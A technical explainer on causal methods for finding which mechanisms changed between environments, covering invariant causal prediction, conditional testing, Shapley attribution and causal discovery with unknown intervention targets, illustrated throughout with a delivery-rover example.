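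Of the eight checkable pairs the method found, six were correct. The top eight pairs from each of four other rankings, including two based on simple correlation, contained one or two correct pairs. Random guessing would get five or more right less than once in a thousand attempts.

The result is impressive but small, and it depended on the settings. A different way of preselecting candidate genes gave five correct pairs out of eight. To guard against failed assumptions, Peters and colleagues had also discarded any target for which no subset fitted the data reasonably well. When they relaxed that requirement, the method found 21 pairs, of which only nine were correct. So a poor fit for every subset was a useful warning sign on real data, although it didn't show which assumption had failed.

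They set the significance level to guarantee at most a 1% chance of even one false pair, yet two of the eight pairs failed the check. One or both may have been true effects that the check missed, since each deletion was measured only once. But they think the data probably violate the assumptions of linear relations and no strong hidden causes. The 75% success rate is good evidence that the method can find real causes, but the two failures are a reason to doubt its stated error rate.

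### Nonlinear relations

The original tests assume that the target depends linearly on its parents. If the real relation is nonlinear, the true parents can fail the test while a wrong subset passes, and the guarantee no longer holds. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example where the output includes an effect of the target.

"Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models" compares six kinds of test that allow curved relations. The most consistent one fits a single flexible model to the data from all environments, then checks whether its errors have the same distribution in each. This test can miss some large changes. For example, if Y rises with X in one environment and falls equally steeply in another, the pooled model finds no relation, and its errors can have the same distribution in both. A test that also checks whether the errors relate to X in the same way in each environment would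 detect the reversal.

For one target, the method did worse with 5,000 samples than with 2,000. The fitted model was slightly biased, and the larger sample made the test sensitive enough to that bias to reject the true parents. No conditional test avoids this kind of problem without assumptions about the shape of the relation.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues used the fertility data to check whether the accepted models predict well in a new environment. They left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. The models' intervals were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time and did so 88% of the time. Intervals from a random forest, a standard prediction method that used all nine variables, contained it only 61% of the time, partly because they were usually much narrower.

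*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) cites two extensions of invariant causal prediction, from 2025 and 2026, to general types of target variable. They matter for a yes/no target like lateness, which a linear model with Gaussian noise describes badly.

### Unknown environments

The method so far assumes that the user knows which environment each observation came from. A deployed agent usually has one long stream of data and doesn't know when conditions changed. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) adapts the method to this case. The adapted test divides the sequence at a grid of possible change points, compares the resulting segments, and rejects a subset of candidate causes if its relation to the target differs too much between any two segments. The threshold comes from simulating the test on data with no change,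 so the many comparisons don't inflate the error rate.

Pfister and colleagues warn that running an ordinary change detector first and treating the segments it finds as environments can invalidate the guarantee or weaken the test. In their simulations, not knowing the change points reduced power only slightly.

They applied the method to monthly data from 1999 to 2017 on the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc, with nine candidate causes. Most of their tests pointed to the Swiss National Bank's foreign currency investments and Swiss GDP. Both are plausible, but the true causes aren't known. The result also depended on the choice of test, because only changes in the variance of the exchange rate were large enough to reject the empty set. A test for changes in its average would have found no causes.

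### The number of subsets

With p candidates there are 2ᵖ subsets to test, so each extra candidate doubles the work. Peters and colleagues tested all 8,192 subsets of 13 attributes in data on 4,739 American school pupils, and 1,565 passed. Twenty candidates would have over a million subsets.

The search can stop early if the empty set passes, or if two subsets with nothing in common pass, because the output must then be empty. Other shortcuts add assumptions. In the gene experiment, Peters and colleagues preselected ten candidates for each target and tested only subsets of up to three, which left 176. If the preselection drops a true parent, that parent becomes a hidden cause.

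*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) examines how much of this computation better algorithms could avoid. Single variables that are invariant on their own are easy to find, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of variables and environments, but searching for larger sets is hard. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) offers an approximate search that runs for as long as the user chooses, regardless of the number of subsets.

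### Why testing every variable is not enough

To find the changed set, an operator might run the method three times, with each of the rover's variables as the target in turn. The table shows what would happen with unlimited data from training and one new environment.

| New environment | Target: wet ground | Target: slips | Target: lateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rainier | Empty (nothing passes) | {W} | Empty (no variable in common) |
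| B: worn tyres | Empty (the empty set passes) | Empty (nothing passes) | {S} |
| C: closed road | Empty (the empty set passes) | Empty (the empty set passes) | Empty (nothing passes) |

The outputs alone aren't enough to identify which mechanisms have changed. In C, all three outputs are empty, although only one mechanism has changed. The reasons in brackets are more useful, because in each row exactly one target has no predictor set that passes the test, and that target is the changed variable.

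This pattern can easily fail. If the operator combines training, A, B and C in one analysis, every mechanism has changed in at least one of them, so no subset passes for any target. If a heavy load goes unmeasured, no subset passes for either slips or lateness in B, so the operator would wrongly blame the road as well as the tyres. With limited data, the operator misses a real change if even one subset passes because its test lacks power.

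Using the method this way to learn the whole graph also creates a logical problem. Perry and colleagues point out that if every target's mechanism were invariant, no mechanism would ever change, and there would be nothing to learn from. Pfister and colleagues note that the method can be applied to each variable in turn if the user first removes the data in which that variable's own mechanism was altered. The user must therefore already know which mechanisms changed.

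Two lines of work avoid this circularity. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) assumes that the functions linking variables to their causes stay fixed, and proves that two additional environments are then enough to identify the whole graph. This assumption helps find causes but rules out changes to those functions. Perry and colleagues instead use their Mechanism Shift Score to compare environments in pairs and prefer the graph that implies the fewest changed mechanisms.

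If the operator already knows the graph, the search over subsets is unnecessary. The rover would need three tests, one for each variable given its parents, instead of twelve.

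## Finding the changed mechanism when the causal graph is known

When the causal graph is known, the operator compares P(X | parents of X) in the old and new data for each variable X, and adds X to the changed set if the two distributions differ significantly. With three tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level of each from 5% to about 1.7%.

Suppose environments A and C occur together: the weather is rainier and the road has closed, so 61.4% of deliveries are late. The operator has records of 1,000 training deliveries and 100 new ones. If the counts match the probabilities as closely as whole numbers allow, the comparison looks like this:

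| Mechanism | Rate compared | Training | New | Changed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(W) | Wet ground | 200 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | Yes |
| P(S \| W) | Slips on wet ground | 100 of 200 | 35 of 70 | No |
| | Slips on dry ground | 80 of 800 | 3 of 30 | |
| P(D \| S) | Late after a slip | 144 of 180 | 30 of 38 | Yes |
| | Late without a slip | 82 of 820 | 31 of 62 | |

The changed set is {W, D}. The overall slip rate has risen from 18% to 38%, but S is not in the set because the slip rate on each kind of ground has not changed.

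### Why separate tests are enough

The KL divergence between the two environments splits into one term per mechanism. Write P for the training distribution and P′ for the new one. Both factorise along the same graph, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

log [P′(w, s, d) / P(w, s, d)] = log [P′(w) / P(w)] + log [P′(s | w) / P(s | w)] + log [P′(d | s) / P(d | s)]

The KL divergence is the average of the left side over the new data. Averaging the right side gives one divergence for each mechanism. For a variable with parents, this means working out the divergence at each value of the parents and weighting it by how common that value is in the new environment. The term for slips, for example, is

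P′(wet) × KL(slips on wet ground) + P′(dry) × KL(slips on dry ground)

| Environment | Wet ground | Slips | Lateness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rainier | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| B: worn tyres | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C: closed road | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A and C together | 0.58 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

No term can be negative, so changes in two mechanisms can't cancel out as they can in the overall rate of lateness. If the environments differ, at least one term is above zero, and testing each mechanism separately can find it.

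Any factorisation can split the total, but only the causal one isolates the change. In environment A, factorising in the reverse order splits the same 0.58 into 0.05 for lateness, 0.06 for slips given lateness and 0.47 for wet ground given slips.

The size of a term is harder to interpret than whether it is zero. The same road closure has a term of 0.42 in C but 0.32 in A and C together, because it affects only deliveries without a slip, and these are rarer when it rains more. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues use this decomposition to attribute shifts to mechanisms in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). They think this dependence on the parents' distribution is hard or even impossible to avoid.

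### Tests for continuous causes

Comparing rates works when the parents take only a few values. If the rover recorded water depth in millimetres instead of wet or dry, almost no two deliveries would have the same value, so the operator would need a conditional two-sample test that pools information from similar deliveries. Both datasets must cover the same range of parent values. If the new city is never dry, its data can't show how well the tyres grip dry ground. Each test also needs some further assumption. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves that, when the parents are continuous, no valid test has useful power without one.

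One option is to measure distances between outcomes. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, define the following quantity for each parent value x:

2 × (average distance between an old and a new outcome) − (average distance between two old outcomes) − (average distance between two new outcomes)

All the outcomes come from records whose parent values are close to x. The result is zero if the mechanism is the same at x and positive otherwise, and the test combines the results over all x. Yan and Zhang set the threshold by repeatedly replacing each outcome with one drawn from records in either dataset that have similar parent values, which simulates an unchanged mechanism. The method assumes that the distributions vary smoothly with x. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the sample size, and with four or more parents the smoothing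 introduces a bias that doesn't become negligible even in large samples.

Lee and colleagues describe a second approach, which reweights one dataset so that the parents have the same distribution in both, then applies an ordinary two-sample test to the parents and the outcome together. To test the rover's slips in environment A, the operator would weight each wet delivery by 0.2/0.7 and each dry one by 0.8/0.3. The weighted slip rate is then 0.18, the same as in training. In B the weights are all 1, because the weather hasn't changed, and the slip rate stays at 0.38. The two-sample test can use a classifier or the kernel statistic MMD. The approach assumes that the operator can estimate the weights accurately, which is difficult when there are many parents.

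The third approach uses an independence test. Budhathoki and colleagues combine the two datasets, label each record as old or new, and test whether X is independent of the label given X's parents. Yan and Zhang object that such tests assume the label is random, but here the number of records with each label is fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues solve this by drawing the two sample sizes at random and discarding a few records to match those sizes, which preserves the test's guarantees in large samples.

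The Generalised Covariance Measure is one test that an operator can convert in this way. It regresses both X and the label on the parents, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The regressions must be reasonably accurate, and the test can miss a mechanism change that raises X for some parent values and lowers it for others.

### Testing each feature given all the others

Some methods locate a shift without a graph. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, test whether the distribution of each feature given all the others has changed. They designed the method for sensor networks in which an attacker has taken over some sensors, and they explicitly assume that no sensor's value causes another's.

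When features do cause one another, the method can flag variables whose mechanisms are intact. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of X given everything else depends on X's own mechanism and on the mechanisms of the variables that X directly affects. A changed mechanism therefore tends to implicate the variable's parents too:

| Environment | True changed set | Flagged, given parents | Flagged, given all others |
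| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rainier | {W} | {W} | {W} |
| B: worn tyres | {S} | {S} | {W, S} |
| C: closed road | {D} | {D} | {S, D} |
| A and C together | {W, D} | {W, D} | {W, S, D} |

In C, for example, the probability that a late delivery on dry ground involved a slip falls from 0.47 to 0.15. This happens even though the tyres haven't changed, because late deliveries now have another common cause.

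*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) instead trains a classifier to tell old data from new and uses its feature importances to locate the shift. This has the same problem. In B, an ideal classifier would give weight to both wheel slip and ground wetness, because it would need both to tell the old data from the new.

Kulinski and colleagues report good results for a single compromised sensor in the setting their method was designed for. They simulated 25 sensors and an attacker who replaced one sensor's readings with that sensor's earlier readings in random order. Tests of one sensor at a time found almost none of these attacks, because each sensor's own distribution was unchanged. The best version of the new method detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96% of the time when the sensors were strongly related, but only 13% of the time when they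 were nearly independent. With three compromised sensors, its precision and recall were usually below 75%, even though the method was given the number of compromised sensors.

Detection was harder on real data, which also drifted naturally. The standard threshold raised an alarm whether or not there was an attack when it was tested on measurements of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in their original time order. A threshold that allowed for drift missed nearly all the attacks.

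### How much each mechanism contributed

An operator may find many changed mechanisms and have time to investigate only a few. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that this is normal in a large system such as a supply chain, where some part is always changing. They therefore measure how much each mechanism contributed to a change in an outcome, such as how often the rover is late.

Their method starts with the training mechanisms, replaces them one at a time with the new ones, and recalculates the outcome after each replacement. With A and C together, lateness rises by 0.388, from 0.226 to 0.614. The contributions depend on the order of replacement:

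| Order | Rain | Road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain first | 0.366 − 0.226 = 0.140 | 0.614 − 0.366 = 0.248 |
| Road first | 0.614 − 0.554 = 0.060 | 0.554 − 0.226 = 0.328 |
| Average | 0.100 | 0.288 |

Rain contributes less once the road has closed because a slip then raises the probability of lateness from 0.5 to 0.8, instead of from 0.1 to 0.8. The averages are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among cooperating players. They always add up to the total change, and a mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero. The mechanism for slips gets zero in every order, so leaving it out of the table makes no difference.

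Attribution can rank the mechanisms differently from the KL divergence, so the easiest change to detect isn't necessarily the most harmful. The divergence is larger for rain (0.58) than for the road (0.32), but the road accounts for almost three quarters of the extra lateness.

Contributions can also be negative. In the environment with more rain and new tyres, whose effects on lateness cancel out, the Shapley values are +0.105 for the rain and −0.105 for the tyres.

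### Averaging over orders or following the graph

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* that when the graph puts the variables in a unique order, the Shapley average includes impossible orders. Instead of averaging, they recommend switching each mechanism to its new form only after those of its causes. For the rover, that means using the "rain first" row, which attributes 0.140 to rain and 0.248 to the road.

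In simulations of prices, units sold and revenue, this method came closer to the true contributions than Shapley values did when two mechanisms changed. But the true contributions were defined using the causal order, so the comparison favours this method by design. The claim that the other orders are impossible is also debatable, because a road can close before the weather changes, even though wet ground comes before lateness on any one delivery.

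The choice matters less if the operator wants to know how much a repair would reduce lateness. Reopening the road while the rain continues would reduce it by 0.248, and drier weather with the road still closed would reduce it by 0.060. These numbers come from starting in the new environment and reversing one mechanism at a time, and neither method gives both of them.

### Estimating the contributions from data

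The contributions in the rover example come from exact probabilities. In practice, an operator has to estimate each mechanism twice, once from each dataset, and the two estimates will differ even if the mechanism hasn't changed. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest first testing whether each mechanism has changed. If the test detects no change, the mechanism gets a contribution of zero, and the operator can estimate it from both datasets combined.

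In the simulations, one to four independent causes added up to a target, and the means of randomly chosen variables shifted. Linear regression, which matched the true relation, recovered the contributions well. With 500 observations per dataset and shifts between 1 and 5, its errors summed over all variables averaged 0.29. Boosted trees, a more flexible method, did much worse and didn't match linear regression even with 4,000 observations. The test was easy because contributions to a sum don't depend on the order in which mechanisms are replaced, and the method was given the true graph.

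Budhathoki and colleagues also applied the method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census, treating men and women as the two environments. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They attributed nearly all of the income gap to the mechanism for occupation given education.

Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, developed an estimator that depends less on the choice of model. Suppose the rover's operator wants to know the rate of lateness if only the rain had changed. There are two standard ways to estimate it:

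- **Regression:** Learn the rate of lateness on wet and dry ground from the training data, then average over the new weather: 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.366.
- **Reweighting:** Give each wet delivery in the training data a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each dry one a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, then take the weighted rate of lateness, which is also 0.366.

The new estimator starts with the regression estimate and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors on the training data. Suppose the regression ignores the ground and predicts 0.226 for every delivery. Its estimate is then 0.226, but the correction is

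0.2 × 3.5 × (0.45 − 0.226) + 0.8 × 0.375 × (0.17 − 0.226) = 0.140

which restores the correct answer of 0.366. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average to zero and the correction does no harm. In a longer causal chain, each step has its own regression and weights, and only one of the two has to be right at each step.

Simulations by Quintas-Martinez and colleagues confirmed this. When only the regressions or only the weights were wrong, the combined estimator did as well as the method that relied on the correct one. When both were wrong, its errors were much larger. The estimator also provides confidence intervals, and it needs only a causal ordering of the variables instead of the full graph.

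They applied it to 2015 survey data on 32,519 US workers, using the same graph as the 1994 analysis, but found a different main cause. Women earned $7.91 an hour less than men on average, and most of the gap came from the mechanism for wages given education and occupation. Differences in occupation widened the gap slightly more than differences in education narrowed it. The two studies used different years and measures of pay, so the disagreement doesn't show that either method failed, but it is a reason not to treat the 1994 result as settled.

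The outcome can also be a model's performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same swapping procedure, with reweighted training samples, to explain why a model that outlines structures in medical images performs worse in deployment.

### Causal maps of a deployed system

Engineers can often get the causal graph of a software system from the system itself, since they know which outputs feed into which inputs. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing this structure at several levels and applying attribution at each one.

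Their example is a company that predicts which customers are likely to leave and sends them promotions. When the promotion rankings shift, the search has up to three stages:

1. A map of the whole system has one variable for each subsystem's output. If attribution points to the data on customer activity, the alert goes to the team that maintains that data pipeline.
2. A map of the pipeline includes its settings and operational status, such as the rate of parsing errors. If attribution points to one of these, the search ends there.
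3. If it points to the raw data entering the pipeline, a map of the outside world helps to check for a natural explanation, such as a service outage that reduced customer activity.

The same approach could help the rover's operator tell real rain from a software fault in the moisture sensor. It doesn't always identify the cause, because if no known external factor explains the shift, the cause could be an internal fault or something missing from the map. The approach also requires detailed records that link each decision to the data behind it, which few current tools provide. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested it in experiments.

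### When the graph is wrong

A missing arrow can wrongly add variables to the changed set. If the operator doesn't know that wet ground causes slips, they compare only the overall slip rate, which rises from 0.18 to 0.38 in environment A, and wrongly blame the tyres. An unnecessary arrow from wet ground to lateness would do less damage. The operator would compare lateness given both slips and wet ground, which would give the right answer but split the data into smaller groups.

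Hidden common causes are a bigger problem. As with invariant causal prediction, if a heavy load went unmeasured, the operator would blame the road as well as the tyres in environment B. Including a possible hidden cause in the graph prevents this error, but may make it impossible to confirm a real change. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Conditional Independence* that adding arrows or hidden causes to a graph never increases the smallest number of changed mechanisms needed to explain the data, and may reduce it.

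They also show that some changes are detectable despite hidden causes. Suppose a hidden load may affect both slips and lateness in environment C, but the mix of loads is the same as in training. If the rule for lateness hadn't changed either, the share of deliveries that would be late without a slip would be the same in both environments. In training, 73.8% of deliveries had no slip and arrived on time, so that share is at most 26.2%. In C, 41% had no slip and arrived late, so it is at least 41%. The rule for lateness must therefore have changed.

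Such inequalities are hard to derive for larger graphs, so Rahman and colleagues instead use neural networks arranged to match the graph. For each variable, they keep its mechanism the same in both datasets, let all the others change, and check how well the networks can reproduce the data. If no such networks can reproduce both datasets, that variable's mechanism must have changed. With limited data the fit is never perfect, so they rank the variables by how poorly the networks fit.

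A test of how a wrong graph affects the ranking used 100 simulated datasets with six measured variables, four hidden ones and three changed mechanisms. With the right graph, the three changed variables ranked highest in 84% to 88% of cases. Adding 50% more arrows and hidden causes made no significant difference, but deleting half of both reduced the figure to 76%. The best competing method scored 65%. These figures measure only whether the ranking was right, and an operator wouldn't normally know that exactly three mechanisms had changed.

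The Shapley method is less robust. When Zhou and colleagues used it with a graph whose arrows were reversed, it wrongly identified several mechanisms as changed, more than a simple accounting method that ignored causes did. It also failed when the graph left out the arrows between the causes of revenue, and when there were only 30 observations per period, even with the correct graph.

Testing the graph against the data did not prevent these errors. A standard test failed to reject the graph with missing arrows. It could not have rejected the graph with reversed arrows, because that graph connected every pair of variables and so implied no independence to test.

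## Finding the changed mechanism when the causal graph is unknown

When the causal graph is unknown, an operator has to learn both the graph and which mechanisms have changed from the same data. The new environment helps because it acts like an unplanned experiment, and its effects provide evidence about which way the causal arrows point.

Data from a single environment usually don't determine the causal graph. In the rover's training data, wet ground (W) and lateness (D) are independent given slips (S), and no other independence holds. Three graphs imply exactly this pattern: the true chain W → S → D, the fork W ← S → D and the reversed chain W ← S ← D. Such a set is called a Markov equivalence class, and more data from the same environment cannot distinguish between its members.

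### Adding the environment as a variable

The standard method is to combine the datasets into one table and add a column, E, that records each row's environment. A causal discovery algorithm, which infers causal graphs from data, then treats E as another variable, but one that no variable in the system can cause. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's mechanism differs between environments, so the changed set is all the variables E points to. For data from training and environment A, the correct graph is E → W → S → D.

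*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called CD-NOD that uses this device. The method first links E to every variable, then removes the link to any variable that is independent of E, either overall or given some of the other variables. In A, slips depend on the environment overall but not once we know the state of the ground, so the method removes the link from E to S. It keeps the link from E to W because no test finds them independent. E can also be a time index, which suits mechanisms that change gradually.

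Leaving E out can create false arrows. Suppose the weather gets rainier and the road closes at the same time, and the operator pools equal numbers of training and new deliveries. Among deliveries without a slip, 41% are late on wet ground and 21% on dry ground, because the wet deliveries come mostly from the period when the road was closed. An algorithm that ignores E could wrongly infer that wet ground delays the rover directly. Within each environment, the rates for wet and dry ground are equal, so the false arrow disappears when the algorithm takes E into account.

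*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) extends the idea to several context variables, such as one for the city and another for the tyre supplier. The framework pools the data, adds the context variables and runs an existing causal discovery algorithm with some background knowledge about the contexts. The user doesn't need to know which mechanisms each context affects. The framework can handle hidden common causes and feedback loops if the chosen algorithm can.

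The introductory example is the correlation between playing violent computer games and aggression among school pupils, which a hidden common cause could explain. Suppose some countries ban the most violent games. If aggression is lower under the ban, but the ban makes no difference among pupils who play for the same amount of time, then the pooled data imply that playing affects aggression. The researcher does not have to assume that the ban works by reducing play.

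### Why a single change reveals direction

A change that is simple in the true graph looks complicated in a wrong one. In environment A the true graph needs only one changed mechanism, P(W), while all three factors of the reversed chain change, as we saw earlier. Bayes' rule gives their values:

| Factor of the reversed chain | Training | A: rainier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(D) | 0.226 | 0.366 |
| P(S \| late) | 0.18 × 0.8 / 0.226 = 0.637 | 0.38 × 0.8 / 0.366 = 0.831 |
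| P(W \| slip) | 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.18 = 0.556 | 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.38 = 0.921 |

Someone who believed the reversed chain would have to accept that three separate mechanisms changed at once, by exactly the amounts that more rain would produce. The same count for each environment and each graph in the equivalence class gives:

| Changed mechanisms, compared with training | A: rainier | B: worn tyres | C: closed road |
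| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W → S → D (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W ← S → D | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| W ← S ← D | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Either A or B is enough to identify the true graph. C rules out the reversed chain but not the fork, because closing a road doesn't show how wet ground and slips are related. We can still diagnose the change, because the changed set is {D} in both remaining graphs.

Perry and colleagues prove that, for two variables, if either P(cause) or P(effect | cause) changes, then both P(effect) and P(cause | effect) change. So if exactly one mechanism has changed, we can tell which variable is the cause, whatever the shape of the relation. The proof assumes faithfulness: variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because effects happen to cancel out.

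If both mechanisms change, both directions need two changes, so counting changes doesn't distinguish them. CD-NOD has a second stage for such cases, which relies on the independence of mechanisms. Over many environments, P(W) and P(S | W) vary separately. More rain alters both P(S) and P(W | S), the mechanisms in the wrong direction, so those two tend to vary together. CD-NOD estimates this dependence in each direction and chooses the direction with less. This requires many environments or a long record, since two environments provide only one change.

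### Unknown intervention targets

Much of this work comes from genetics, where the changed mechanisms are called "intervention targets". Gene-editing tools can cut DNA at unintended sites, so researchers may not know everything that an experiment altered. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (Squires, Wang and Uhler, 2019) shows that, under a faithfulness assumption, researchers with unlimited data can identify the targets and narrow down the graph as far as if they had known the targets from the start.

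The criterion matches the pattern seen with invariant causal prediction. A variable belongs to the changed set if its distribution differs between environments no matter which other variables we condition on. In environment B, only slips meet this criterion.

The environment with more rain and new tyres violates the assumption. The mechanism for slips has changed, but the overall slip rate is still 0.18, so the criterion finds {W} and misses S. Squires and colleagues give a similar example with one cause and one effect, in which the causal influence halves and the noise grows just enough to keep the effect's distribution the same. A graph with the arrow reversed also fits both datasets perfectly with a single changed mechanism, so no algorithm can choose between the two graphs.

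For randomly chosen numbers, an exact cancellation has probability zero. I don't find that entirely reassuring for deployed systems, because people respond to changes.

An operator who fits better tyres because the weather has turned wet is trying to cancel its effect. Near-cancellations are also much more common than exact ones, and detecting them takes a lot of data.

Applying the criterion directly would take 2ᵖ⁻¹ tests per variable, which is over half a million with 20 variables. Squires and colleagues therefore search for the graph and the changed set together, with an algorithm called UT-IGSP:

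1. Put the variables in some order from causes to effects, and find the graph with the fewest arrows that fits the baseline data in that order.
2. Test whether each variable's distribution given its parents in that graph differs between the baseline and each new dataset.
3. Score the order by adding the number of arrows to the number of changed mechanisms.
4. Reverse arrows to reach new orders, move to any order with a lower score, and stop when there is none.

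For the rover in environment A, adding the number of arrows to the number of changed mechanisms gives the true graph a score of 2 + 1 = 3 and the reversed chain 2 + 3 = 5. The score has to count arrows because the order W, D, S also needs only one changed mechanism and would otherwise tie with the true graph. That order takes three arrows to fit the data, so it scores 3 + 1 = 4.

Squires and colleagues tested UT-IGSP on 100 random linear systems of 20 variables. Each system had five altered datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 samples, and each alteration had one known target and up to three unknown ones. When there were unknown targets, UT-IGSP recovered the graph better than the other algorithms tested, including two that assumed the known targets were the only ones. On real measurements of proteins in human immune cells, it did about as well without any information about the targets as it did when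 given the intended ones. However, the experimenters had designed those interventions to avoid unintended effects, so this was a fairly easy case.

Other methods treat the joint search as one optimisation problem. *PACER* (2026) describes how DCDI, a neural-network method from 2020, learns a probability that each mechanism has changed in each environment, with a penalty that favours few changes. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) selects a baseline graph and the targets for each environment together. It covers only interventions that cut all the arrows into a variable, so it would suit a slip sensor that outputs random readings but not worn tyres, which still grip better on dry ground.

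### The Mechanism Shift Score

Perry and colleagues turn the counting argument into a method for any number of variables and environments. For a candidate graph, their Mechanism Shift Score counts the variables X whose distribution P(X | parents of X) differs between two environments, and sums this count over all pairs of environments. The method selects the graph with the lowest score. For each pair, the conditional distributions that differ under that graph are the mechanisms identified as changed.

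Training, A, B and C make six pairs:

| Graph | Changes for W | Changes for S | Changes for D | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W → S → D (true) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| W ← S → D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| W ← S ← D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The operator needs to compare the environments in pairs. An operator who pools all four and checks only whether each distribution ever changes will find that all three factors change in every graph. E then points to W, S and D, and the algorithm can't orient the other arrows. Pooling makes the changes look dense even though each new environment changes only one mechanism.

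Under faithfulness, no graph can score lower than the true one, because conditioning on other variables never hides a changed mechanism. The rover data violate this assumption between A and B. The true graph has two changed mechanisms, but each of the other graphs has only one, since the slip rate is 0.38 in both environments. An operator with data from only those two environments would choose a wrong graph. With data from all four, the other pairs of environments outweigh the misleading one.

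The true graph may still tie with others, so Perry and colleagues also bound the probability that it wins outright. In the simple case where every mechanism differs between any two environments with the same probability ρ, the bound for n environments and an equivalence class of K graphs is

P(only the true graph has the lowest score) ≥ 1 − K × [1 − ρ(1 − ρ)]^⌊n/2⌋

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. With three graphs and ρ = 0.5, it takes 30 environments to guarantee a probability of 95%. With ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9, it takes 88. These are worst-case figures, and the rover needed only training and A. But the formula shows that the method struggles both when mechanisms hardly ever change and when they nearly always do. At ρ = 1, every factor of every graph changes in every pair, all the scores are equal, and the guarantee is empty however many environments there are.

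Simulations with six variables showed the same pattern. When Perry and colleagues gave the method perfect answers about which distributions had changed, it recovered the whole graph after enough environments, while the pooled algorithm recovered only the original equivalence class. The method's advantage shrank when changes were very rare or very common. When the method instead had to use statistical tests on 500 samples per environment, with nonlinear relations, a flexible kernel test worked best and a linear test did noticeably worse. The pooled algorithm usually oriented edges correctly, but it oriented fewer of them.

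They also applied the score to the immune-cell data, with eleven proteins and nine environments. One graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the accepted network. But the search started from that network's equivalence class, so it tested only whether the method could orient the arrows, not find them.

Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs sparse changes and that sparsity is hard to verify. They point out that if every mechanism changes but only a few change by much, tests on limited data will detect only the large changes, so the method may still work. Collecting more data could then make the results worse, because the small changes would become detectable.

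### Comparing precision matrices in linear systems

An operator who only wants to know what to repair may not need the whole graph. For linear systems, Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Intervention Target Estimation in Linear Models*, find the changed set by comparing precision matrices. The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and its diagonal entry for variable i is

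Θᵢᵢ = 1/σᵢ² + (sum of bᵢⱼ²/σⱼ² over the variables j that i directly affects)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the noise in i's mechanism and bᵢⱼ is the strength of i's effect on j. The entry therefore stays the same unless the mechanism of i, or of something that i directly affects, has changed.

Suppose the rover records water depth, slippage in metres and delay in minutes, and that all causal strengths and noise variances are 1 in suitable units. The table shows the diagonal entries after some noise variances rise to 4.

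| Mechanism that changed | Water depth | Slippage | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Water depth | **1.25** | 2 | 1 |
| Slippage | **1.25** | **1.25** | 1 |
| Delay | 2 | **1.25** | **0.25** |
| Water depth and delay | **1.25** | **1.25** | **0.25** |

As with tests of each feature given all the others, the parents of a changed variable come under suspicion too. The algorithm, called CITE, takes the two covariance matrices and clears the innocent variables in three steps:

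1. Discard every variable whose diagonal entry is the same in both datasets. Among the rest, clear those whose own variance is unchanged. When slippage has changed, this clears water depth.
2. Group the remaining suspects by the cleared variables with which they share an ancestor, and put the groups in causal order.
3. Within each group, recompute the entries using only some of the variables. Clear a suspect if any such subset makes its entry equal in the two datasets. The variables that remain are the changed set.

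The last row of the table needs the third step. Slippage has a new variance there because water depth varies more, but slippage's entry is 1 in both datasets if we leave out delay. The number of subsets grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group, which is usually small.

CITE assumes there are no hidden common causes and that the causal order stays the same. It also defines a changed mechanism as one whose noise variance has changed. If worn tyres made slippage rise more steeply with water depth without changing the noise variance, CITE would not count that as a change, although an operator would.

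For Gaussian noise and under some technical conditions, the number of samples needed to find the exact changed set with probability at least 1 − δ is of the order of

d⁴ log p / (ε² δ)

where p is the number of variables, d is the largest number of direct causes and effects that any changed variable has, and ε is the size below which the algorithm treats a difference as zero. Going from 100 variables to 10,000 only doubles the requirement, but doubling d multiplies it by 16. A change in a highly connected variable is therefore much harder to pin down than the same change in a large but sparse system.

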